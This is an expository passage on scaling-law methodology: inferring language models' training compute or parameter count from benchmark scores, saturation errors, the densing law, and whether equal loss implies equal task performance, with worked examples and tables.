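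Controlled comparisons can show what caused a gain, but they take a lot of compute at large scale. Krajewski and colleagues' largest run used 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, and they did not test mixture-of-experts models or the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Their curve can serve as a reference only for recipes tested on the same benchmarks in the same way.

Observational comparisons cover the systems people use. Epoch AI gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that did much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with the same amount of training compute. To convert the difference in scores into an efficiency gain, Epoch AI used a curve of MMLU scores against compute from OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. Those models probably weren't all trained with the same methods. If the larger ones used better methods, the curve is too steep and the estimated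 efficiency gain is too small.

The compute figures are often estimates as well, because many developers do not publish them. Test conditions also vary, because part of the index's data comes from outside sources that gave models different prompts or tools. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main efficiency estimates, but developers do not always disclose distillation either.

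Differences between developers can also be mistaken for progress over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold multiplier is reasonable for comparing the two models, but treating it as one month of progress would imply a gain of 5¹² times, or about 240 million times, in a year. Statistical models that pool many releases are more robust, but some assume that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make one such estimate of the growth rate as much as nine times too high.

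Developers may also train models specifically to do well on benchmarks. To check for this, Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities separately from recent benchmarks on which leading laboratories had reported scores and from others on which they had not. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that chance could explain. The team called the difference small, and it is small on the capability scale, but with k at 0.168 it would double a model's effective compute.

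## Inferring a model's training compute from a saturating benchmark

Many developers do not disclose how much compute they used to train a model, but anyone with access to the model can test it. Researchers who know how scores rise with compute can then estimate the training compute from the model's score. The same calculation gives a model's effective compute, but here the aim is to estimate the compute the developer actually used.

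A benchmark score gives the most precise estimate of a model's training compute when it is in the middle of the benchmark's range. Near the highest and lowest attainable scores, the curve of score against compute flattens, which researchers call saturation, so a tiny difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute.

### Inverting the logistic curve

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so that x = 22 means 10²² FLOP. A common choice for the curve is a logistic function with four constants:

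p = g + (u − g) / (1 + exp(−k(x − m)))

Here p is the score as a fraction, g is the floor, the score a model gets by guessing, and u is the ceiling, the highest attainable score. The midpoint m is the value of x at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling, and k sets how steeply the score rises with each tenfold increase in compute.

To solve for x, subtract g from both sides and invert the fraction:

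(u − g) / (p − g) = 1 + exp(−k(x − m))

Subtracting 1 leaves (u − p) / (p − g) on the left. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

x = m + (1/k) × ln((p − g) / (u − p))

The fraction compares how far the model's score is above the floor with how far it is below the ceiling. The implied compute is zero at the floor, infinite at the ceiling, and undefined for scores outside that range.

Differentiating with respect to p shows how sensitive the answer is to the score:

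dx/dp = (u − g) / (k × (p − g) × (u − p))

The sensitivity is lowest halfway between floor and ceiling, where it equals 4 / (k(u − g)). It grows without limit as the score approaches either one, because one of the two bracketed terms in the denominator approaches zero.

Suppose model M scores 55% on a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and the reference recipe's curve has g = 0.25, u = 0.95, m = 22.5 and k = 2. M's score is 0.30 above the floor and 0.40 below the ceiling, so x = 22.5 + ½ ln(0.75) = 22.36, which corresponds to about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP.

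If the test has 198 questions, like the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, M's score has a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 198), or 3.5 percentage points. Multiplying by the sensitivity of 2.9 gives a standard error of 0.10 in x, which is a factor of 1.27 in compute. The 95% interval for compute is 1.4 × 10²² to 3.6 × 10²² FLOP. The table shows the same calculation for other scores on this test.

| Score | Implied compute (FLOP) | Effect of one more percentage point | One standard error, as a factor |
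|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 × 10²¹ | × 1.26 | 2.2 |
| 40% | 7.1 × 10²¹ | × 1.10 | 1.4 |
| 55% | 2.3 × 10²² | × 1.07 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 3.2 × 10²² | × 1.07 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 1.4 × 10²³ | × 1.11 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 6.1 × 10²³ | × 1.32 | 1.7 |
| 93% | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | × 2.3 | 2.9 |

One percentage point is two questions on this test. Two more correct answers raise the implied compute by 7% for a model scoring 60%, and by a factor of 2.3 for a model scoring 93%.

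The last column also understates the problem near the ceiling, because it treats the curve as a straight line around each score. For a model scoring 93%, a score one standard error lower implies 8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the central estimate, while a score one standard error higher implies nearly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16 times that estimate.

### Sources of error

The error from question sampling is the easiest to calculate but often not the largest. The table gives the direction of each error when the rest of the curve stays fixed.

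| Source of error | Effect on implied compute |
|---|---|
| Question sampling | Either direction; near the ceiling, overestimates are larger than underestimates |
| Wrong answers in the key | Too low for strong models, unless the ceiling allows for them |
| Unknown ceiling | Too low if the assumed ceiling is too high, and too high if it is too low |
| Guessing floor | Too low if the assumed floor is too high, and too high if it is too low |
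| Prompting | Too low if the prompt or answer format confuses the model; too high if the model gets more help than the reference models had |
| Contamination | Too high if the model saw the test questions in training; too low if only the reference models did |
| Errors in the reference models' compute | Flatten the fitted curve, so high scores imply too much compute and low scores too little |
| Extrapolation past the fitted models | Unknown direction |

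The assumed ceiling matters most for strong models. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that always answers correctly scores about 95%. With an assumed ceiling of 100%, a score of 93% implies 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a quarter of the figure in the table above. Even lowering the ceiling from 95% to 94% raises the implied compute at that score by a factor of about 2.2.

A benchmark's ceiling is hard to estimate from models that score well below it, so inferred compute is least reliable for strong models, whose estimates depend most on the ceiling. Krajewski and colleagues' doubtful 51% ceiling for WebQS shows how unreliable such a fit can be. A model that scores above a well-established ceiling has probably seen the answer key, since it is reproducing the key's errors.

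Refitting the whole curve with a different ceiling also changes the midpoint and slope. These changes partly cancel the error for scores within the range of the fitted models, but not for scores beyond it.

The floor causes the same trouble for weak models. With four options, guessing should earn 25%, but Epoch AI recorded GPQA Diamond scores of 6% for Yi-1.5-34B, 14% for Mistral 7B and 21% for DeepSeek LLM 67B. Epoch AI attributes scores below chance to models failing to understand the question format. The logistic formula gives no implied compute for these scores, although Yi-1.5-34B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Lowering the floor to fit such models would distort the estimates for weak models that did follow the format. On the example test, lowering it from 25% to 20% would more than double the implied compute of a model that scored 30%.

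### Two benchmarks plotted against compute

Epoch AI plotted accuracy on two benchmarks against estimated training compute. On GPQA Diamond, most models below 10²⁴ FLOP did little or no better than chance. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, it rose by about 17 points, with much more scatter. The models listed date from June 2023 to October 2024, so these slopes describe that generation and not current models.

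At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, each percentage point on GPQA Diamond corresponds to 21% more compute. For a model that scores 42%, sampling error alone makes the implied compute uncertain by a factor of about two.

The scatter between recipes is larger. DeepSeek-V2 and Nemotron-4 340B both scored 42%, but Epoch AI puts their training compute at 1.0 × 10²⁴ and 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an 18-fold difference. A curve assigns only one compute estimate to a score of 42%, so that estimate must be off by a factor of 4.2 or more for at least one of these models.

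Models with the same compute can also receive very different estimates. Epoch AI lists 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for both Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.1-70B, which Meta released three months apart. The newer model scored 45% on GPQA Diamond, up from 38%, and 39% on MATH Level 5, up from 22%. Based on the two slopes, these gains would imply about four times the compute on GPQA Diamond and ten times on MATH Level 5. Slightly different sampling settings may explain a small part of the change.

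The method gives an even less believable estimate for OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It scored 70% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. Llama 3.1-405B scored 51% with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and extending the slope from there puts o1-preview at about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is almost certainly far more than any developer used on a training run at the time. Epoch AI had no compute estimate for o1 and left it out of the trend.

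### Imputing undisclosed compute

Despite these problems, a rough estimate can be useful. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose what it calls systemic risks, as Epoch AI notes in a study of how many models will exceed such thresholds.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, describes benchmark scores as a fallback for estimating training compute. Epoch AI uses the developer's reported figure if there is one. Otherwise, it prefers to count operations from the model's size and training data, or to calculate them from the chips' speed and the training time. For instance, OpenAI said that training its largest ImageGPT model used the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. Each V100 can perform up to 125 trillion operations a second, and Epoch AI assumed that the chips averaged 30% of that speed,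 which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

When too little is known for either method, Epoch AI collects scores on many benchmarks from models with known compute and fits a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve to each benchmark. It reads off the compute at which each curve reaches the score of the model whose compute is undisclosed. To check the fits, it holds back some scores and tests whether the estimates remain reasonable. Finally, it combines the result with anything else it knows about the developer's computing resources.

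The database gives each estimate, whichever method produced it, a confidence label with a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" means within a factor of 10, and "speculative" means within a factor of 31.

One imputed value is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from March 2024. Epoch AI marks it as low-precision and adds that the model's training compute is known to be similar to GPT-4's. Even a factor-of-3 error in either direction would give a range of 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the benchmark scores alone could not establish whether the model was above or below the EU threshold.

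### Why the answer is effective compute

The hardware calculation for ImageGPT makes no use of how good the model is, so it gives the same answer whether the training recipe was good or bad. A calculation from benchmark scores gives effective compute, which equals the compute actually used only if the developer followed the reference recipe or one that is equally efficient on the test. In general:

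actual compute = implied compute / compute multiplier

For a model with undisclosed compute, the multiplier is usually unknown as well, and one score cannot determine both.

M's implied compute on the example test is 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, but its actual training compute is 10²² FLOP, so an analyst who did not know the true figure would overestimate it by a factor of 2.3. The true value lies outside the 95% interval of 1.4 to 3.6 × 10²² FLOP because the interval covers uncertainty from the choice of questions but not the effect of a better training recipe. As a measure of effective compute, 2.3 × 10²² FLOP is correct by definition, up to sampling error, and it is compatible with the estimate of 2.0 × 10²² FLOP from matching M's loss.

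Estimates for real models can be much further off. If DeepSeek had not disclosed how it trained DeepSeek-V2, an analyst who used Nemotron-4 340B as the reference would have estimated its training compute at 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the EU threshold, but the true figure was a tenth of the threshold.

Epoch AI reduces this error by fitting its curves to models of similar efficiency. For leading language models from 2024, it used only reference models that were at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. But choosing suitable reference models requires judging the undisclosed model's efficiency, which is unknown. If the model is three times as efficient as its reference group, the estimated compute will be three times too high.

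Imputed compute figures create a serious circularity problem if someone later treats them as measurements. If a model's effective and actual compute are both inferred from the same benchmark curve, the multiplier is 1 regardless of how good the training recipe was. Including such models in an analysis would also make the relation between scores and compute look tighter than it is, because their points lie on the curve by construction. Epoch AI therefore advises users to exclude imputed values from any analysis of benchmarks and compute, and its database records how it made each estimate so that users can identify them.

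### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, used an inversion of this kind to measure how good models are for their size. They convert a model's score into an effective parameter count, the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. The model's "capability density" is this count divided by its actual parameter count.

The conversion goes by way of loss. To build the reference curve, the team trained six small models, with between 5 million and 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They fitted the losses to

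L = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The loss here is different from pretraining loss. It measures how well a model predicts the answer to a test question, including a worked solution that GPT-4o wrote, given the question itself.

The small models mostly scored no better than chance, so Xiao and colleagues could not use them to connect loss to scores. For that step they turned to larger, well-trained models from the MiniCPM-3 series and to checkpoints saved during their training. A logistic curve related the models' losses to their scores S:

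S = c / (1 + exp(−γ(L − l))) + d

In this formula, d is the floor and c + d is the ceiling. The team fitted the curve to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and it gave good predictions of the scores of two models with tens of billions of parameters.

Solving both equations backwards gives the effective parameter count N̂:

L̂ = l − (1/γ) × ln(c / (S − d) − 1)

N̂ = ((L̂ − b × D₀^(−β)) / a)^(−1/α)

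D₀ is fixed at one trillion tokens. As in the direct inversion, the logarithm grows without limit near the floor and ceiling. The conversion from loss to parameters can also fail, because a reference model trained on one trillion tokens can't get its loss below b × D₀^(−β), however large it is. As L̂ approaches that value, the effective parameter count goes to infinity, and this can happen before the score reaches its ceiling.

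Xiao and colleagues applied the method to 29 open base models released since Meta's first Llama, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, from 2024, reached about 3. The record density doubled about every 95 days. The version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law", revealing inherent trends in efficient development*.

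Density is easy to confuse with a compute multiplier, but it ignores how long a model trained. By the rule of six, the reference model would need 6 × N̂ × D₀ operations, and the real model used 6 × N × D. Dividing one by the other gives

compute multiplier = density × D₀ / D

Epoch AI lists Gemma 2 9B as trained on 8 trillion tokens. With a density of 3, its compute multiplier is 3/8, or about 0.4. Training it took more compute than the reference recipe would have needed for the same scores, but it has a third of the parameters. This can benefit a developer, since smaller models are cheaper to run. Between the first Llama, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Gemma 2 9B, density rose at least 30-fold, but the multiplier may have risen by as little as fivefold. Xiao and colleagues attribute the growth in density largely to more and better training data.

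The growth rate may also be too high. The team used developers' own reported scores where it could, and it warns that many base models are now pretrained on instruction data similar to the benchmarks. If this has become more common, some of the apparent growth in density comes from contamination. The team also says the rate depends on its choice of benchmarks and reference models.

### Estimating size from rare facts

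Inverting a benchmark score can recover an actual property of a model, such as its parameter count, if the score depends on that property and little else. Tests of factual recall may suit parameter count, because a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem but needs parameters to store a fact such as the year an obscure journal was founded.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested this with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, 1,311 of which remained after a check for ambiguity. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Li then left out each model in turn, refitted the line to the rest and used it to predict the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the actual size. The 90%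 prediction interval extended about 3.2-fold in either direction.

The line also appears to be stable over time, unlike the trends for reasoning tests. If the densing law held for these questions, scores at a given model size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a gain of 0.13 points a month, which was not significantly different from zero. Li says this falsifies the densing law, but Xiao and colleagues measured broader exams and reasoning and coding tests, so the two trends can both be real. Newer training methods may improve reasoning at a given size without increasing the number of facts a model stores. This is encouraging for inferring size, because an old reference curve for rare facts would still apply to a new model.

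The estimates for individual closed models are less reliable. Li estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, but only two of the reference models are large enough to anchor estimates above one trillion. Li could not estimate the size of Gemini 3.1 Pro, because using its answers to assign questions to the second-hardest tier had inflated its score.

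Scores also depend on how often a model guesses. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus line fell from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the fall to newer versions declining to answer more often, not to smaller models. Penalising wrong answers, instead of treating them like refusals, could change a developer's estimates by a factor of two to three.

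Scores also depend on whether a model reasons before answering. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.3 points higher when it did, with the same parameters. On Li's line, this difference corresponds to about 12 times as many parameters.

An exact parameter count is not enough to calculate training compute. The rule of six also requires the number of training tokens, which developers often withhold if they withhold the parameter count.

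### Harder tests, joint fits and intervals

The simplest remedy for saturation is to choose a test on which the model scores near the middle of the range. On the example test, one standard error in the inferred compute stays below a factor of 1.5 only for scores between about 37% and 87%. Those scores correspond to training compute from about 5 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 65-fold span. A harder test shifts this useful range to higher compute but does little to widen it, so weaker models score near the floor.

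Li's tiers show how mixing questions of different difficulty can let a benchmark cover a wider range of model sizes. Each tenfold increase in parameters added only 7 points in the easiest tier, where most models already did well, and 2 points in the hardest, where few answered anything correctly. In the fourth tier it added 30 points. Although each S-curve saturates, the average of seven with different midpoints is close to a straight line over a wide range of sizes.

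If researchers have estimates x₁, x₂ and so on from separate tests, with standard errors s₁, s₂ and so on, they can weight each estimate by 1/s²:

x̂ = Σ(xⱼ / sⱼ²) / Σ(1 / sⱼ²)

Saturated tests then automatically get little weight. Suppose M also takes an easier test of the same length, with the same curve shifted towards lower compute, and scores 93%. The standard error is 0.47 on the easier test and 0.10 on the original, so the easier test gets only about 5% of the weight.

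Fitting all the scores at once is better still. A score at or above the ceiling has no finite implied compute, so it can't enter the average, but a joint fit can still use it as evidence that the model is strong. The Epoch Capabilities Index takes this approach. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it now fits 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models.

Adding questions and tests reduces errors that vary between questions or tests, but it does not remove an efficiency difference that raises every score. If the recipes in use typically differ in efficiency by a factor of 3, or 0.48 in x, that difference and M's sampling error of 0.10 give a total error of 0.49. Four times as many questions would halve the sampling error but reduce the total only to 0.48.

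An interval shows how uncertain the compute estimate is. Because implied compute always rises with the score, each end of the score's interval can be converted directly into an end of the compute interval. For a model at 93% on the example test, the 95% interval for the score runs from about 89% to 97%. The lower end implies about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The upper end is above the test's ceiling, so any upper limit on compute has to come from other evidence, such as how many chips the developer had.

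## When equal loss means equal task performance

Matching by loss gave model M a compute multiplier of 2.0. In the earlier example of two weighted tests, M's multiplier was 1.6 on the knowledge test and 32 on the reasoning test. Whether such figures agree depends on each task's link function, which is the curve that maps a model's pretraining loss to its expected score on that task.

### The shared-link condition

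Suppose that a model's score on task j depends only on its loss L, and that the same link function h_j applies to every model:

S_j = h_j(L)

Suppose also that h_j is strictly monotone, which on most tasks means that a lower loss always brings a higher score. Then two models have equal scores on the task if and only if they have equal loss.

Loss-matched and task-matched effective compute must then coincide. If the reference recipe's loss curve is L_ref(C), its score curve on task j is f_j(C) = h_j(L_ref(C)). Inverting that curve at the score of a model with loss L gives

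C_j = f_j⁻¹(h_j(L)) = L_ref⁻¹(h_j⁻¹(h_j(L))) = L_ref⁻¹(L)

The last expression is the loss-matched effective compute, which does not depend on the task. Every task therefore gives the same figure, however quickly its scores rise with compute. So does any weighted average of tasks whose scores all rise as loss falls. In the example, changing the weights moved M's multiplier between 2.2 and 12, which could not have happened if equal loss had meant equal task performance.

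The proof requires all losses to come from the same held-out text. It also fails wherever h_j is flat, because a model that scores at chance on a hard exam could have any loss in a wide range. For a single model, the loss-based and task-based figures for effective compute agree on task j exactly when the model's loss and score lie on the reference recipe's link function.

Xiao and colleagues' densing law assumes that equal loss means equal task performance, because it fits the relationship between loss and task performance on MiniCPM models and then applies it to models from many other developers.

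### The size of the gap

Now give the new recipe its own link function, and let δ_j be its height above the reference recipe's link function at the new model's loss. A reference model with the same loss would score δ_j points less on the task. To make up the difference, the reference recipe needs more compute. If its score rises by b_j points with each tenfold increase in compute, and the curve is roughly straight over the distance, then

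C_j / C_L ≈ 10^(δ_j / b_j)

where C_L is the loss-matched effective compute and C_j the task-matched one.

M's loss-matched effective compute is 2.02 × 10²² FLOP. At that budget the reference recipe would score 56.1% on the knowledge test, and M scores 54%, so δ is −2.1 points. Dividing by the slope of 20 gives −0.105, a factor of 0.79, which lowers M's multiplier from 2.0 to 1.6. On the reasoning test, the reference recipe would score 33.1% and M scores 45%. With a slope of only 10, that difference of about 12 points multiplies M's effective compute by nearly 16.

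For an average with weights w_j, the exponent in the same formula becomes Σ w_j δ_j / Σ w_j b_j. Equal weights give 9.9/30 for M, or a factor of 2.1, which reproduces the combined multiplier of 4.3 found earlier. Shifts partly cancel in an average only if they are in opposite directions.

The slope b_j is the link function's steepness times the loss curve's steepness, so it shrinks as the loss nears its floor. On M's reference curve, loss falls a third as fast with log compute at 1.85 nats as at 2.15 nats. If the link function is equally steep at both points, a shift that doubles effective compute at 2.15 nats multiplies it by eight at 1.85 nats.

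A two-point shift in task performance is equivalent to 26% more compute if performance rises 20 points with each tenfold increase in compute, but to ten times as much compute if it rises only 2 points. A two-point shift can be easy to miss in a plot where all models appear to follow one curve.

### Models trained on the same data

A link function relates pretraining loss to task accuracy in two steps. The first step relates pretraining loss to the loss on the correct answers to a task's questions, and the second relates that answer loss to the share of questions answered correctly. The evidence that different models follow the same curve is strongest for the first step.

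Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six datasets. The datasets ranged from educational web pages to pure computer code. For each multiple-choice question, the team measured the model's loss on the text of the correct answer, given the question. Among models trained on one dataset, a shifted power law connected the two losses:

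L_task ≈ K × (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_task

E_train is the floor of the training loss, and E_task is the answer loss a model would have at that floor. The team fitted K and κ to the data. Both are positive, so a lower training loss always goes with a lower answer loss, which is a condition of the proof. On most tasks κ was below 1, so equal drops in training loss brought successively larger improvements in answer loss.

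Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted the curves to runs of at most 4.84 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The curves extrapolated well to models with 3.3 billion parameters trained on about 20 times more compute. The fits were noisier for tasks other than HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages. They suspect that poor estimates of the floors cause many of the failures.

The same kind of law connects losses on two different texts, so switching the held-out text should change effective compute little for models trained on the same data. But all 528 models used one architecture and one training method, so their shared curve doesn't show whether models with different architectures or training methods would also share a curve.

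Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested this with more than 6,000 checkpoints from models including the transformers Llama and GPT and the state-space model Mamba, which carries a fixed-size summary of the preceding text from token to token. They varied one factor at a time. Changing the training data moved the loss-to-loss curve substantially, while changing the architecture moved it only slightly. Model size, context length, learning rate and weight decay had almost no effect.

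An earlier version of the paper listed both the data and the tokenizer as deciding factors. The version presented at ICML 2025 compares tokenizers in bits per byte and finds only minor differences. One group of published models deviated, possibly because they use the same weights to embed tokens and to predict them.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that models trained on the same data with similar losses will perform similarly on downstream tasks. This is the shared-link condition for a single dataset, with answer loss in place of accuracy. They support this conclusion by comparing Mamba and Llama models of nearly equal size after about 8 billion tokens of training. In the table, pretraining loss is measured on held-out text from the model's own training corpus, and task loss is averaged over five benchmarks.

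| Training data | Parameters | Pretraining loss, Mamba / Llama | Task loss, Mamba / Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | about 420 million | 2.90 / 2.90 | 3.88 / 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | about 365 million | 2.98 / 2.98 | 4.18 / 4.36 |
| The Pile | about 420 million | 2.75 / 2.75 | 4.70 / 4.68 |
| The Pile | about 365 million | 2.83 / 2.82 | 4.93 / 5.02 |
| C4 | about 420 million | 3.17 / 3.17 | 4.75 / 4.78 |
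| C4 | about 365 million | 3.25 / 3.27 | 4.97 / 4.92 |

Four of the six pairs differ in task loss by less than 0.1 nats. In the other two, trained on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, Mamba's task loss is lower by 0.16 and 0.18 nats. Comparing the two Llama models trained on that corpus gives a rough conversion to pretraining loss. One has 0.08 nats lower pretraining loss and 0.32 nats lower task loss than the other, so a task-loss difference of 0.18 nats corresponds to about 0.045 nats of pretraining loss, or 1.5%. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, reducing loss by that much takes about 35% more compute. Each model was trained only once, so part of Mamba's lead may be chance.

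Results on individual tasks vary more than the average. The larger FineWeb-Edu models have almost the same loss on HellaSwag, 3.01 for Mamba and 3.02 for Llama. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Mamba's loss is 0.46 nats lower. But among the models trained on the Pile, Llama has the lower ARC-Easy loss at one size and Mamba has it at the other, so this test is noisy.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, looked at accuracy as well as answer loss. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on one corpus, Dolma 3. Some runs repeated the same text up to 64 times. Others added paraphrases that a small language model had written in styles such as FAQs and tables. The team used loss to measure how many fresh tokens one repeated or paraphrased token is worth.

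Task results plotted against validation loss fell along one curve per task, for runs of every size and type. This was true of accuracy on five benchmarks, including HellaSwag and the reading test SQuAD, and of answer loss on tests too hard for models this small, such as GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. If the runs do share these curves, the exchange rate between fresh and repeated tokens is the same whether measured by loss or by task results.

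Including paraphrases makes this a harder test than using repetition alone, because text in question-and-answer form might have raised benchmark scores more than its loss suggested. Still, every paraphrase came from a document in the same corpus, and all models had the same architecture. Qin and colleagues also don't report how much the results scatter around the curves, so shifts of a point or two remain possible.

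### Models trained on different data

The constants in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' law depend on the training dataset. For example, when a model is trained on web text with little code, its loss on code falls by less and less as its loss on web text falls. The fitted curve levels off well above the loss that models trained on code can reach. If web text is the reference data, a code-trained model could therefore have infinite effective compute as measured by loss on code. Its effective compute as measured by loss on web text could be less than the compute actually used.

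Less extreme changes to the training data also matter. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the assumption that a large model trained on a new dataset will have the same answer loss as a model of equal size trained on FineWeb-Edu. The predicted losses were off by an average of 9% on HellaSwag and 25% on ARC-Easy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that even removing duplicate documents from the Pile moved the curve slightly.

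In *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, the Intern-NCP Team (2026) trained a model with 8.9 billion parameters on 5.73 trillion tokens, then tried three versions of a shorter second stage. From V1 to V3, the final training loss fell with each version, while benchmark performance got worse.

Loss and ability may still be linked, because each version was trained on a different mixture of data and its training loss was measured on that mixture. V3's lower loss may only mean that its text was easier to predict. The team also measured the loss of all three versions on the same set of about 100 million tokens, which consisted of worked answers by another language model. On this text, the order of the losses reversed.

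| Measure | V1 | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on competition mathematics answers | 0.574 | 0.595 | 0.608 |
| MATH-500 score | 43.74% | 41.66% | 37.21% |
| Loss on programming answers | 0.733 | 0.750 | 0.760 |
| HumanEval score | 45.60% | 42.19% | 39.96% |
| HellaSwag score | 66.40% | 67.30% | 67.25% |

V1 had the lowest loss and the highest scores in mathematics, programming, science and logical reasoning. Loss appeared to be a poor predictor of task performance mostly because the comparison used losses on different texts, which the shared-link condition does not allow.

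HellaSwag doesn't fit this pattern. V1 came first on HumanEval and last on HellaSwag, and no single loss can match both rankings if a lower loss always means a higher score. The conflict is small, since the HellaSwag differences are under one point, but it suggests that when recipes differ in their data, the loss must be measured on text that resembles the task to predict task performance.

### From answer loss to accuracy

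Even if pretraining loss predicted answer loss perfectly, it might not predict accuracy well. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explained in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends on how the probability of the right answer compares with the probabilities of the particular wrong answers offered. Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 10%, so both have an answer loss of 2.3 nats. One gives each wrong answer 5% and gets the question right, while the other gives one wrong answer 12% and gets the question wrong.

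Accuracy can also stay flat while answer loss improves. In one example from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, Mamba never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, even though its answer loss followed the usual power law. Effective compute is undefined for such a model when matched on accuracy, but it can still be calculated by matching answer loss.

*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* shows the problem at a larger scale by comparing a new model with OLMo-3-7B, a standard transformer trained on the same data. The new model predicts groups of four tokens, which the report calls concepts, as well as single tokens. The table gives the new model's results minus OLMo's after the second stage. Answer loss is in bits per byte, so a negative number in that column is an improvement.

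| Benchmark | Change in answer loss | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | −0.023 | −3.7 points |
| MBPP, another programming test | +0.011 | +1.9 points |
| GSM8K | +0.024 | +3.3 points |
| LAMBADA, a word-prediction test | −0.014 | +0.7 points |

Loss and score both improved only on LAMBADA. On HumanEval, the new model had lower loss on the correct programs but wrote fewer correct programs. On MBPP and GSM8K, its loss was higher but its score improved. Chance could explain the difference on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, but is a less likely explanation on GSM8K, which has more than a thousand. A model may also reach the right number by steps that differ from the answer key's, in which case its loss on the key understates its ability.

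Average scores tracked loss more consistently. After the first stage, the new model's training loss was 0.091 nats lower than OLMo's, and its average score was 2.45 points higher. After the second, the differences were 0.027 nats and 0.59 points. The ratio was fairly steady, at 27 points per nat in the first stage and 22 in the second, given that the two stages used different data. None of the accuracy benchmarks fell in the first stage, but eight of 27 did in the second, including four of the six coding tests.

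The team attributes the coding results to the small share of code in the second-stage data, about 10%. Training loss averages over the whole mixture, so a model can lower it by predicting the other 90% better while getting worse at code. At those shares, a 0.02-nat drop in loss on the other data offsets a 0.18-nat rise on code. Two architectures could therefore have equal loss on identical data but different link functions for coding tasks.

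The contrast between averages and single tasks also helps explain why other studies disagree. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) used pretraining loss to predict a model's average error over 17 tasks. The model was trained with more than 20 times the compute of the runs used to make the prediction. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that Gadre's team made this claim only for averages over many carefully chosen tasks.

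In a meta-analysis of existing data, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined tasks individually and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. It also found that small changes in experimental set-up could completely change the scaling pattern. These results are compatible with Gadre and colleagues' success, because selecting tasks removes those that scale unpredictably and averaging cancels much of the noise in the rest.

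The 39% is not an estimate of how often the shared-link condition holds. A task whose scores jump suddenly may not fit a simple scaling law, but all recipes can still follow one monotone curve. A task can also scale smoothly within each recipe while the recipes follow different curves. Testing the condition requires plotting several recipes together, as in the studies by Mayilvahanan and Qin.

### Loss at its floor, and larger models

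Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) challenged the condition more directly in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They used simplified datasets on which models can reach the lowest possible loss. After a model reached that minimum, training it for longer changed its downstream performance but not its loss. Using a larger model or a different training algorithm had the same effect.

Liu and colleagues' result seems to contradict Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that model size did not move the curve. The results probably differ because the models were at different distances from the loss floor. By the formula for effective compute, every model at the floor has infinite loss-matched effective compute, so loss cannot rank these models. Language models trained on ordinary text stay well above the floor, where a larger model usually has a different loss as well. Liu and colleagues' result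 still proves that loss need not determine task performance, and it may matter more as models approach the limits of their data.

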